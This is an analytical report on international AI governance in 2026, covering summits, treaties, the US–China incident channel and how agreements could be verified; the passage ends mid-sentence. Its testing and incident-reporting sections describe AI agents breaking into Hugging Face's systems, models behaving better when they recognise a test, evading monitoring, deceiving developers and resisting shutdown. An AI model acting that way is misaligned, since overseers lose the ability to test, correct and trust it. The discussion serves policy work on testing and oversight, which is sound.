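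Supporters of a universal agreement also argue that outsiders have little reason to respect rules written by a small group of countries. After India's nuclear test in 1974, seven exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict sales of nuclear technology. India spent decades condemning it as a cartel and built its own reactors and weapons anyway. A few AI powers that set rules for everyone else could expect a similar response, particularly if the rules protected their own companies.

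### The argument for starting with a few

The United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, according to Scientific Panel figures that Tanner and colleagues cite. An agreement between the two governments could therefore restrain most frontier development.

Fewer parties also mean fewer chances for someone to refuse. Suppose each government independently had a 95% chance of accepting a text. The chance that all would accept it is about 90% for two governments, 70% for seven, and one in 20,000 for 193. The example exaggerates the difficulty because real governments follow their allies and the General Assembly can adopt a text by vote without everyone's agreement. It is more accurate for bodies that decide by consensus.

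The weakness of the argument for a smaller group is that the two countries that matter most, the United States and China, are also the main rivals. Limiting talks to those two removes possible objections from the other 191 UN members but leaves the most serious disagreement in place. A group of allies can avoid that disagreement only by leaving China out.

The 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests supports both sides. Three governments negotiated it, and more than 100 states later joined. France and China refused to join and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

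### The summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, whether deliberate or unintentional. The declaration was not binding and set no limits. A smaller group of governments that did not include China also agreed with leading companies that state institutes should test new models before release.

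The most specific promises came from companies at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies, later joined by four more, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would state what level of risk the company considered intolerable, and the company would not develop or deploy a model it could not keep below that level. The Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed, although China's government did not sign the ministers' statement at the same summit.

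The commitments were voluntary, and the companies kept them unevenly. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published theirs before the Seoul summit, so the commitments had little to do with those. But Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in early February 2025, as the deadline arrived, which suggests that a public promise with a date had some effect.

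Publishing a framework is also easier than following it. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but did not give a detailed account of its safety testing until weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them, and the commitments named nobody who could settle the dispute.

Later summits included more countries and focused less on catastrophe. About 60 countries and organisations, including China, signed the Paris declaration, but the United States and Britain declined. Nearly 90, including the United States and China, signed the New Delhi declaration of February 2026, which dealt mostly with access, skills and economic benefits. At the New Delhi summit, companies promised to share data on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages.

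The number of signatories had roughly tripled since Bletchley Park while the safety content had shrunk, which fits the argument for small groups. But the American government had also changed, and India would probably have chosen development as its theme however many countries it invited.

### The G7 at Évian

The G7 should find agreement easier, since its seven members are allies and the EU also takes part. At Évian, France, in June 2026, the leaders held a working lunch with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other AI companies. According to Kirton's *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (2026), the summit was only the second G7 summit with a formal session between leaders and company representatives, after one in 2011. An analysis by the Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan research institute, describes the companies as "quasi-diplomatic players" at the summit.

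G7 leaders agreed to have finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). The G7 Research Group (2026) at the University of Toronto thinks the substance of the summit's digital commitments more than made up for their smaller share of the total. That seems generous on frontier AI, because asking officials to study a problem does not restrain any developer.

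The leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models. The US government had recently blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most powerful models (Euronews, 2026). Access to AI, which divides rich and poor countries at the UN, was therefore also a problem among close allies.

Small groups of states also do not always follow up their own agreements. In 2023 the G7 produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers through its Hiroshima AI Process, and companies can report publicly on how they apply it. The reporting framework was updated in May 2026, but Tanner and colleagues found that G7 leaders did not mention the process in their texts at Évian the following month.

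### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has gone further legally by adopting a treaty on AI. Its members negotiated the treaty with the EU and 11 other states over two years, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024 and requires its parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It excludes national defence and does not limit the capabilities of frontier models.

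The convention is meant to be legally binding but is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States, Britain and Japan. Only the EU had ratified it, and the EU does not count towards the three Council of Europe members required.

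The convention also lets governments choose how to cover private companies, which build most of the leading models. A government may apply the convention's principles and obligations to them or address the risks they pose by other appropriate measures. Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second. The EU said it would apply the convention to companies through its own AI Act, so ratifying the convention changed little for developers in Europe.

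Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer whose work Portfolio summarises, calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that governments gain a reputation for supporting binding rules before the rules require much of them. A signature still has some legal effect, since a signatory must not defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify. Diplomats have agreed on a text, but more than two years after the signing ceremony, the difficulty is now getting it through each government's own parliament or ministries. Negotiating among fewer states does not make that step faster.

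### Washington and Beijing

The US–China dialogue involves the fewest governments and has the most potential influence on frontier AI. American and Chinese teams had discussed AI during economic and trade talks before Xi visited Washington in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). On 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. China made nearly the same promises in its statement, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the American one. The main difference is that the Americans wrote "SI", for super intelligence, where the Chinese wrote "AI".

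Neither statement is a treaty, and neither limits what a developer may build. Before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that the US and China would also share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

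Governments also need to learn about an incident before they can warn anyone. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the US and Chinese governments would each first have to require their major companies to report serious incidents to them. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on.

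Triolo expects that an AI agent's unauthorised access to computers in either country could trigger an alert. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would meet Triolo's test but might not meet Chan's. A high threshold would keep minor cases out of the channel, but it could let both governments stay silent about the warning signs that researchers most want to study.

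Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement. This would go further than Biden and Xi's 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. But the agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's foreign ministry reported a general aim of keeping AI under human control and did not mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Until China confirms Bessent's version, it is safer to treat it as an American account of the talks than as a commitment by both states.

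Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, had led the first round of the dialogue in September, and the second was due on 27 November, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. Three days earlier, Gilad Abiri had argued in the Chinese outlet Caixin that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would shift the talks from responding to accidents to preventing them, but it would also touch on how each country's companies compete.

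A channel between two rivals can close when relations get worse. China and the United States agreed in 1998 to hold talks on avoiding accidents at sea and in the air. The meetings stopped in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda*. An AI channel that closed in the same way would be unavailable when a misunderstanding was most dangerous. The usual remedy is practice, so Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want the two governments to talk regularly before they face an emergency.

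### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an accord with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives its formal title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The accord involves only one government, so it is not an international agreement, but it covers several of the companies that an international agreement would need to restrain.

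Each company promised four layers of control over its models. Its developers monitor what the models can do and try to stop them from hacking other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and so does an external auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

The accord is voluntary and is not a new law (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so two companies could both pass their audits while meeting different standards. The audit reports go to the companies' own boards, so outsiders depend on the companies for most evidence of compliance.

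The promise may still have some legal consequences. American regulators have taken companies to court for breaking their published privacy policies, arguing that this deceived customers. They could try the same against a developer that claimed to follow the accord but did not. The accord also allows that governments may turn its measures into law.

| Agreement | Members | Main promise | Legal force | Evidence of compliance |
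|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | To cooperate on the risks of the most capable models | None | Britain and others set up testing institutes |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Published frameworks; no model above the company's own risk limit | Voluntary | METR counted 12 published frameworks in 2025 |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations | Wider access to AI and its benefits | None | Hard to test, because the promises are general |
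| G7 at Évian, 2026 | Seven countries and the EU | To study the effects of frontier models and protect children online | Political only | Little public evidence on frontier models |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | 21 signatories | AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Binding on those that ratify, once in force | Only the EU had ratified by October 2026 |
| US–China dialogue and channel, 2026 | Two countries | To discuss risks and report incidents | Political only | First talks held in September; no published alert threshold by mid-November |
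| White House accord, 2026 | One government and six companies | Four layers of control, including outside audits | Voluntary | Audit reports go to company boards |

Small groups have reached agreements faster and in more detail than the UN has. No UN text on AI contains a promise as specific as the Seoul commitment not to deploy a model above a stated level of risk. But companies made that promise and set the levels themselves. Governments have been about as cautious in these groups as they are at the UN, and the only treaty in the table came from the Council of Europe, where 57 states and the EU took part in the negotiations.

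### Whether these forums compete with the UN

Some of the UN's work on AI began elsewhere. The governments that met at Bletchley Park commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, which the UN's Scientific Panel later used as a source. The UN has also influenced efforts outside it, since France presented the September 2026 Council meeting as part of the groundwork for its Paris Call.

In two older cases, a few governments drafted a text and a UN body then helped it reach more states than they could have reached alone. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to a disarmament conference in Geneva. Other governments won changes, including a commitment to pursue disarmament, and the General Assembly endorsed the result in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. The G7 set up a group in 1989 to write standards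 against money laundering, and in 2005 the Security Council strongly urged every state to apply them.

China says it sees the two levels as compatible. When a journalist asked whether the dialogue with Washington would be enough to govern AI worldwide, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the UN should remain the main channel, Xinhua reported. The Trump administration treats its smaller agreements more as a substitute for UN agreements, and has never offered them as drafts for the UN.

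The danger of competition is greatest when a small group also controls access to technology. Tanner and colleagues describe Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips, minerals and AI that had 24 signatories by the summer of 2026. Participants in their closed discussion said many of those governments wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models. Some feared that Pax Silica and China's proposed organisation would divide AI governance into two camps. A government that depends on one camp for its models may hesitate to support a UN rule that its supplier opposes.

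The same participants doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless China and the United States cooperated on particular issues. One suggested that the UN should coordinate existing institutions instead of writing new frameworks. Incident reporting would suit that role. The EU, California and the US–China channel could each define a serious incident differently, and a company might then file several reports that nobody could compare. The UN could promote one definition without running a reporting system itself.

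On present evidence, a few governments are more likely than all states to agree on a first rule, and the UN is more useful for spreading it. The case for small groups would be much stronger if the United States and China published a threshold for alerts, used the channel in a real incident and kept it open during a crisis over Taiwan. It would be stronger still if other governments then adopted the same threshold.

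Evidence that developers were moving to avoid rules, or that dangerous models were coming from outside the United States and China, would strengthen the case for an agreement among all states. The two countries' combined share of the largest supercomputers also matters, because their governments could restrain much less if it fell from 90% to 60%. A common definition of a serious incident from the Global Dialogue in May 2027 would also favour the UN, particularly if the US–China channel still lacked one. If neither forum can agree on that definition, the number of parties is probably not the main obstacle.

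## Whether the proposed agreements could be checked

Even if governments agreed on what counts as a serious incident, each would want to know whether the others were keeping their promises. Arms control specialists call checking this verification. Amodei and Altman's most concrete requests to the Council were a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, common tests for dangerous models, and reporting of serious incidents. Compliance would be much easier to check for some of these than for others.

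### A ban on using AI to make biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) already forbids the weapons themselves, so a useful ban would require each state to make companies on its territory test how much advanced models help with such weapons, and restrict any model that helps too much.

The convention has few means of checking this. The treaty on chemical weapons has an inspectorate in The Hague, but the BWC has only a small support office in Geneva. Negotiations on a binding protocol began in the 1990s and broke down in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that the proposed inspections would miss violators and expose commercial and military secrets.

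In the worst known breach of the convention, the Soviet Union secretly employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons after joining it. Western governments began to grasp the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989.

A government that suspects a breach today can complain to the Security Council. Russia did so in October 2022, making accusations about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation. The other three permanent members voted against it, and the ten elected members abstained. The Secretary-General can also investigate the alleged use of biological weapons, but not their development. According to Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026), Russia, China, Iran and 15 other states asked in October 2026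 for a review of the rules for investigating alleged use, the core of which has not changed since 1990.

AI companies can see some things that no inspector could, because most people use the leading models through the companies' own servers. In September 2026 Anthropic documented, for the first time, misuse of its models that could support work on biological weapons. NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, a post by Nathan Paxton of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, describes how the company tried to judge users' intentions. It combined technical signs, such as whether a request involved a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, with social ones, such as the user's institution and any attempt to hide a location. In one case its Claude model supplied information because the research was about attenuation (weakening a pathogen), which is also a way to make vaccines. Paxton concludes that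 knowing someone used a biological tool reveals almost nothing about why they used it.

A malicious user could also split the work between several AI models, DNA suppliers and equipment sellers, so that none of them received an alarming request. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, RAND, an American research organisation, found that combining these ambiguous signals may reveal a pattern. No company can build a system to combine them alone, but governments could require companies to contribute to one. DNA orders are worth checking because the buyer needs a physical delivery, whatever software designed the sequence.

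RAND also warns that well-resourced groups, including states, might get around controls on access. For example, a military laboratory could run an open model on its own computers. It would therefore be reasonably easy to check whether companies, or terrorists who depend on them, were breaking a ban, but very hard to check whether the governments that signed it were.

Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, thinks calls for such an agreement are disconnected from reality. Equipment for making biological weapons also has peaceful uses, and he recalls that negotiators once considered restrictions on breweries. Remote checks can also go badly wrong. In 1998 the United States bombed a medicine factory in Sudan, relying partly on a soil sample. Lewis describes the suspected weapons as biological. American officials said the sample contained an ingredient of nerve gas, a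 chemical weapon, but this difference does not affect his point about remote evidence.

Supporters of a ban can answer that the BWC has been useful without inspectors. Biological weapons have spread less widely than many people feared, and CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of reports by the independent observer Richard Guthrie, gives the convention much of the credit. A ban covering AI models could similarly give governments a reason to pass national laws and prosecute people who break them, even if a determined state could still cheat.

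### Trump's AI verification system

In September 2025 Trump told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a surprise because the United States had resisted verification for more than twenty years. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a blog post by a long-time participant in BWC meetings, notes that Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject and that no fact sheet followed.

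American officials said more at a lunchtime event in Geneva that December. The flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" among the questions for discussion. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary for arms control, suggested that AI could help governments complete the declarations they exchange under the convention. He also thought it could flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect outbreaks early and improve the screening of DNA orders. Most of these uses would help a government police its own territory. According to The Trench, DiNanno mentioned verification only at the end and did not connect it to AI, and the speakers avoided questions about how to establish that such a system worked.

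Others saw an opening. In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) urged the convention's members to spend less time analysing the details and more time using the unexpected political support. NTI welcomed the attention from a head of state. In *Statement on Biological Weapons*, written for the Assembly's First Committee, Lentzos (2025) saw a chance to modernise the convention, provided governments did so in a way that strengthened confidence and cooperation.

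The most realistic version of the idea would use AI to help governments collect, compare and interpret information. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that AI can do this but cannot create a verification regime that governments have not agreed to. Software could, for example, translate declarations and compare them with scientific papers and equipment purchases. It might then show officials which laboratory was worth visiting, though the convention would still give them no right to visit it.

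Even a very accurate system would produce mostly false alarms, because violations are rare. Suppose it screens 10,000 laboratories, five of which are working on weapons. If it catches 90% of the guilty and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent, it will flag four or five real violators and about 100 innocent laboratories, so fewer than one flag in twenty will be correct. Someone would have to investigate the false alarms, and governments would have to trust the system enough to accept those investigations in their own laboratories. China is unlikely to trust a system that only Americans have built and trained.

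The BWC's members have meanwhile been negotiating through a working group they set up in 2022. The Trench reported that the group's draft report would create another group to develop verification measures, possibly including legally binding ones. According to CBW Events, the United States raised questions about the phrase "legally-binding" at the August 2026 session. CBW Events' daily accounts of that session do not mention an American AI system. By the end of August delegates had provisionally agreed about 93.5% of the text, but the group works by consensus and nobody is committed to any part until everyone accepts the whole. The last session was due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, ahead of a review conference in 2027.

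The administration may also lack the staff to develop its proposal. About 30 people worked on biosecurity in Biden's White House, while Trump's has a small group that includes a part-time RAND employee, according to UNN's *The Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post report.

### Common tests for loss of control and misuse

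Under a common testing standard, a state would promise that companies on its territory would test advanced models in an agreed way before releasing them. Developers still run most tests themselves, though government institutes and independent groups such as METR test some models.

In November 2024, American, British and Singaporean government institutes jointly tested Meta's Llama 3.1 model as part of a new international network that China did not join. They found that small differences in method could change the results, even though the tests covered fairly harmless subjects such as general knowledge and languages.

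Two testers can get different results from the same model if one makes more attempts than the other. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task on 5% of its attempts. A tester who tries once will most likely report that the model cannot do it, while a tester who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. Results also differ if testers give the model different software tools or more time, or if only one of them switches off its safeguards.

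Tests of the same danger may also measure different things. A model can answer difficult written questions about viruses and still be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory. In a 2025 trial, novices who used AI models in a real laboratory did not gain the expected advantage. RAND and the research group SecureBio studied the transcripts and found that the models had often given incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. Newer models may do better, so a government would need to repeat such trials, which take much longer than written tests.

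Loss of control is harder to test for than misuse. Testers can measure whether a model is able to escape from a test environment by asking it to try, but this does not show whether it would try unasked, and a model that recognises the test may behave better than usual. Testers could instead check the company's defences by instructing a model to evade monitoring and seeing whether the company catches it. This gives useful evidence even if nobody can tell what the model would otherwise do, although a more capable model might get past defences that stopped the current one.

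To agree on a standard, governments would have to fix the tools, time and number of attempts allowed, and decide what score triggers a duty to restrict a model. They would also have to keep the most sensitive questions secret, since publishing them could help an attacker and let developers train their models on the answers. The score would probably be the hardest part to agree on. Lewis recalls that in talks on conventional arms, China took care to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. Either country could try the same with AI, for instance by proposing a limit just above its own best model's score.

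Evaluators could catch some violations by repeating the tests on the version of a model that the public uses. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software reduced emissions during official tests, and in 2014 researchers measured the exhaust on the road and found that emissions were higher. But testing public models would not reveal anything about models that a company uses only internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test, so a standard that applied only before release might have come too late. To cover internal use, governments would need evaluators inside the companies or a legal right to inspect them.

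### Reporting serious incidents

Existing laws define a reportable incident in different ways. The EU's AI Act mainly covers harm, such as death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, but it also covers violations of fundamental rights. California's SB 53 includes some warning signs, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in that involves no data theft and injures nobody might meet neither definition.

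For an international system, an incident could be reportable if an AI system did any of the following:

- entered a computer or network without permission from its owner
- evaded monitoring or resisted shutdown, except in a test designed to provoke that behaviour
- gave someone substantial help towards a weapon of mass destruction.

This definition does not require actual harm, because near misses are often the best warning of worse to come.

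Suppose, in a simplified version of the Australian case, that an agent under test in California gets into a hospital database in Melbourne. The report could reach the Australian government as follows:

1. **Monday, detection:** The hospital's security software notices an account downloading far more records than usual. Staff close the account and save the logs, but cannot tell whether a person or an AI system was using it.
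2. **Tuesday, attribution:** The hospital traces the traffic to a cloud company, which contacts the customer that rented the servers. That customer is the AI developer, and its own records show that its agent was responsible.
3. **Tuesday, classification:** The agent had no permission to enter the database, so the developer must report the incident even though no patient came to harm.
4. **By Friday, notification:** The developer has 72 hours to inform a contact point in the American government, which informs its Australian counterpart. The report names the system, says whether the developer has stopped it, and lists other computers it may have reached.
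5. **Within a month, follow-up:** Once the hospital has repaired the weakness, the developer publishes an account that leaves out any details an attacker could reuse.

Attribution is the weakest step, because it depends on the developer keeping good records and answering honestly. But the hospital has its own logs, so a developer that hides the incident risks being exposed. This makes reporting easier to check than the other two proposals, at least when an AI system affects someone outside the company. If an agent tries to escape and fails, there may be no outside evidence. Governments would then depend on whistleblowers and evaluators who work inside the company.

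Nuclear accident reporting offers a precedent. The Soviet Union did not disclose the Chernobyl explosion of 26 April 1986 until a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. That September, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which requires states to report releases that could matter for safety in another country. A similar AI agreement would also have to define when an incident matters to another country, a question the US and China had not publicly answered for their own channel by mid-November.

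### The atomic energy and aviation agencies as models

In May 2023 Altman and two OpenAI colleagues wrote that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence, and Guterres welcomed the idea within weeks. IAEA inspectors weigh uranium and plutonium, seal containers and install cameras to check that governments are not diverting the material to weapons. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) instead sets common safety standards for air travel and audits how well governments apply them, while national regulators certify aircraft and airlines.

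| Feature | How it works now | Whether it carries over to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Counting dangerous material | The IAEA tracks uranium and plutonium | Partly: inspectors could count chips, but not copies of a model |
| Inspecting the most advanced states | The five recognised nuclear powers choose which sites to offer the IAEA | No: an AI agency would need access to the United States and China from the start |
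| Common technical standards | States adopt them through ICAO and declare where their own rules differ | Yes, but AI tests would need updating far more often |
| Auditing governments | ICAO checks whether national regulators can do their job | Yes: auditors could assess national testing institutes |
| Withdrawing a dangerous product | Aviation regulators ground a type of aircraft | Only for models that stay on a company's servers |
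| Investigating accidents | States notify each other and investigate to prevent a repetition | Yes, if companies keep adequate records |

The comparison with nuclear material fails most clearly because AI models can be copied. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, and a state that takes that much from a store leaves less behind, whereas a thief who copies an AI model leaves the original in place. A model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, takes up about one terabyte if each parameter needs one byte, so a copy fits on a portable drive.

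The comparison with aviation is also weaker because AI models can be copied. Within three days of the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, in March 2019, regulators around the world had grounded the aircraft, and airlines would have struggled to hide their planes. OpenAI could switch off a model on its own servers, but no regulator could stop the use of every downloaded copy of an open model.

ICAO's methods still seem more suitable for common AI tests, because governments could agree on standards without letting foreign inspectors into their data centres. Governments might also have commercial reasons to comply. In January 2014 the United States downgraded India's aviation safety rating, which stopped Indian airlines from adding American routes until India regained the rating in April 2015. A country with a large market could likewise refuse models from a country whose testing fell below the standard,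 though this would work much better for models sold as online services than for models that are free to download.

The IAEA's history also shows that inspection depends on access. Iraq hid a nuclear weapons programme from its inspectors until after the 1991 Gulf War. The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that the agency said in July 2026 it could no longer fully monitor Iran's nuclear programme. It also reports that Russia had vetoed an extension for the experts tracking breaches of sanctions on Iran. An AI agency could face similar limits on access and similar vetoes, since the United States and China, which have the most AI development to inspect, can both veto enforcement.

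### Research on checking AI agreements

Researchers have concentrated on AI hardware because chips are harder to hide than software. Training a model with 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold, takes about 29,000 chips for 100 days if each manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Satellites and power companies can detect a data centre that size, which needs roughly 40 megawatts of electricity. Running one copy of the finished model might take only a server or two.

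*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews to propose six layers of checks for rules on large-scale AI. One relies on security features built into chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, including whistleblowers.

Several imperfect checks can be reliable when combined. If each had only a 30% chance of catching a violation, and they failed independently, six would catch it 88% of the time. But they might not fail independently, because a government that controls a site could tamper with the devices and intimidate the staff at once. Developers also still have to build much of the technology and test it against attacks. The study covers computing on thousands of advanced chips, so its methods would not catch a small biological model trained on a few dozen.

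*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also found that many of the ideal technical methods were not yet feasible, but that, for three example policy goals, greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, could often replace them. Relying on such access makes an early agreement technically easier but politically harder, because data centres may hold trade secrets and run military software, and neither the United States nor China is likely to welcome the other's inspectors.

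Sceptics can also argue that better methods will reduce the number of chips needed for a given capability. If that number halved every year, the training run above would need about 3,600 chips after three years, and a limit based on computing power would miss a growing number of dangerous models. A government might also have more reason to cheat than under a nuclear treaty if it believed that one secret model could give it a lasting lead.

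An agreement could be worthwhile even if verification missed some small projects, as long as it revealed large violations early enough for other governments to respond. Proponents can also point out that verification research takes time and can begin before there is a treaty. In 1976, an international group of seismologists began designing a system to detect secret nuclear tests, twenty years before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature. The treaty has still not entered into force, but its monitoring stations detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

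## Which UN talks have produced commitments

Verification is useful only once governments have promised something. A promise matters most when it is clear enough for others to tell if a government has broken it, and few of the UN's texts on AI since 2023 contain such a promise. UN officials have generally written the reports and held the meetings that the General Assembly told them to, but it is much harder to find a government that changed its own conduct because the Assembly asked.

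### Two Assembly resolutions on civilian AI

The Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, proposed by the United States, on 21 March 2024 with more than 120 co-sponsors. The resolution, which covers only non-military AI, encourages governments to write their own rules for AI, to have risks identified and reduced before a system is released, and to make it easier for users and outside experts to report faults, misuse and incidents. It already contained weaker versions of several requests that Altman and Amodei brought to the Security Council in 2026.

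In the strongest passage of its resolution, the Assembly called on states to refrain from using, or stop using, AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law. It did not name any such systems or appoint anyone to identify them, so a government that uses AI to watch its citizens can say that its own system complies.

The General Assembly adopted Resolution 78/311, proposed by China, on 1 July 2024 with more than 140 co-sponsors. The Assembly asked richer countries and UN agencies to help developing countries with training, infrastructure and technology, on terms those countries accept. It also called for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, which China could cite against American export controls. The resolution did not specify an amount of money or a deadline.

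China and the United States each co-sponsored the other's resolution, and both resolutions passed without a vote. This was a diplomatic achievement at a time of bad relations, but it was possible partly because neither resolution required either country to do anything it didn't already want to do.

Resolution 78/265 has had little traceable effect on national policy. The European Parliament approved the AI Act, the most demanding AI law of that period, eight days before the General Assembly adopted the resolution, so the resolution did not influence it. In January 2025 the United States, the resolution's main sponsor, revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety. The resolution's clearest effect has been on later diplomatic texts, including Russia's draft of November 2026, which reuse its wording on human rights.

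More followed from resolution 78/311, mostly because China wanted to act on it. In September 2024 China promised ten workshops and seminars for developing countries by the end of 2025, and that December it and Zambia set up a group on capacity-building. These steps are useful but small. Two years later, a lack of money for poorer countries was still Zambia's reason for abstaining on Russia's draft.

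### What the Security Council has adopted

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of the Security Council adopting a resolution or presidential statement on AI itself. Two of its texts come close to the subject. One is a presidential statement on scientific developments in general, which members agreed in October 2024 under Switzerland's presidency, and the other is about terrorism.

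On 11 September 2026, the 25th anniversary of the attacks on New York and Washington, the Council was due to adopt its first presidential statement on terrorism in five years. Global Issues reported that the talks had been tense, partly because members disagreed over references to new technology. The meeting was expected to focus on militants' use of AI, drones and encrypted platforms to recruit and plan attacks.

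A text of this kind concerns one form of misuse and should not be counted as a Council position on how companies should test their models or keep control of them. Still, the difficulty of the talks suggests that the Council would struggle to agree on other AI questions, because terrorism ought to be one of the easiest subjects for it. All five permanent members oppose terrorism, and the Council has had formal arrangements for fighting it since 2001.

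### Autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2025

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN for longer than any other use of AI, so these talks are the best available test of whether discussion leads to commitments. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human approval, and the operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Anews points out that many military drones are not autonomous in this sense, because a person still chooses the target, and that some autonomous weapons do not use AI.

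In May 2013 Christof Heyns, a UN human rights investigator, called for national moratoriums on autonomous weapons. That November the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to discuss them, and experts first met in May 2014. The CCW seemed a sensible forum because its protocols already restricted landmines and incendiary weapons, and in 1995 its parties had banned lasers designed to blind soldiers before they were in general use. However, no major power had much need of blinding lasers by then, while several are now building their armies around autonomy.

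By the CCW's Review Conference in December 2021, 40 countries wanted new law on autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). The organisation mainly blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for preventing negotiations. The United States proposed two years of work on a voluntary code of conduct, which attracted little support. The parties settled for ten days of talks in 2022 to "consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures.

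Supporters of a treaty then turned to the General Assembly, where nobody has a veto. Its resolutions have asked for a little more each year:

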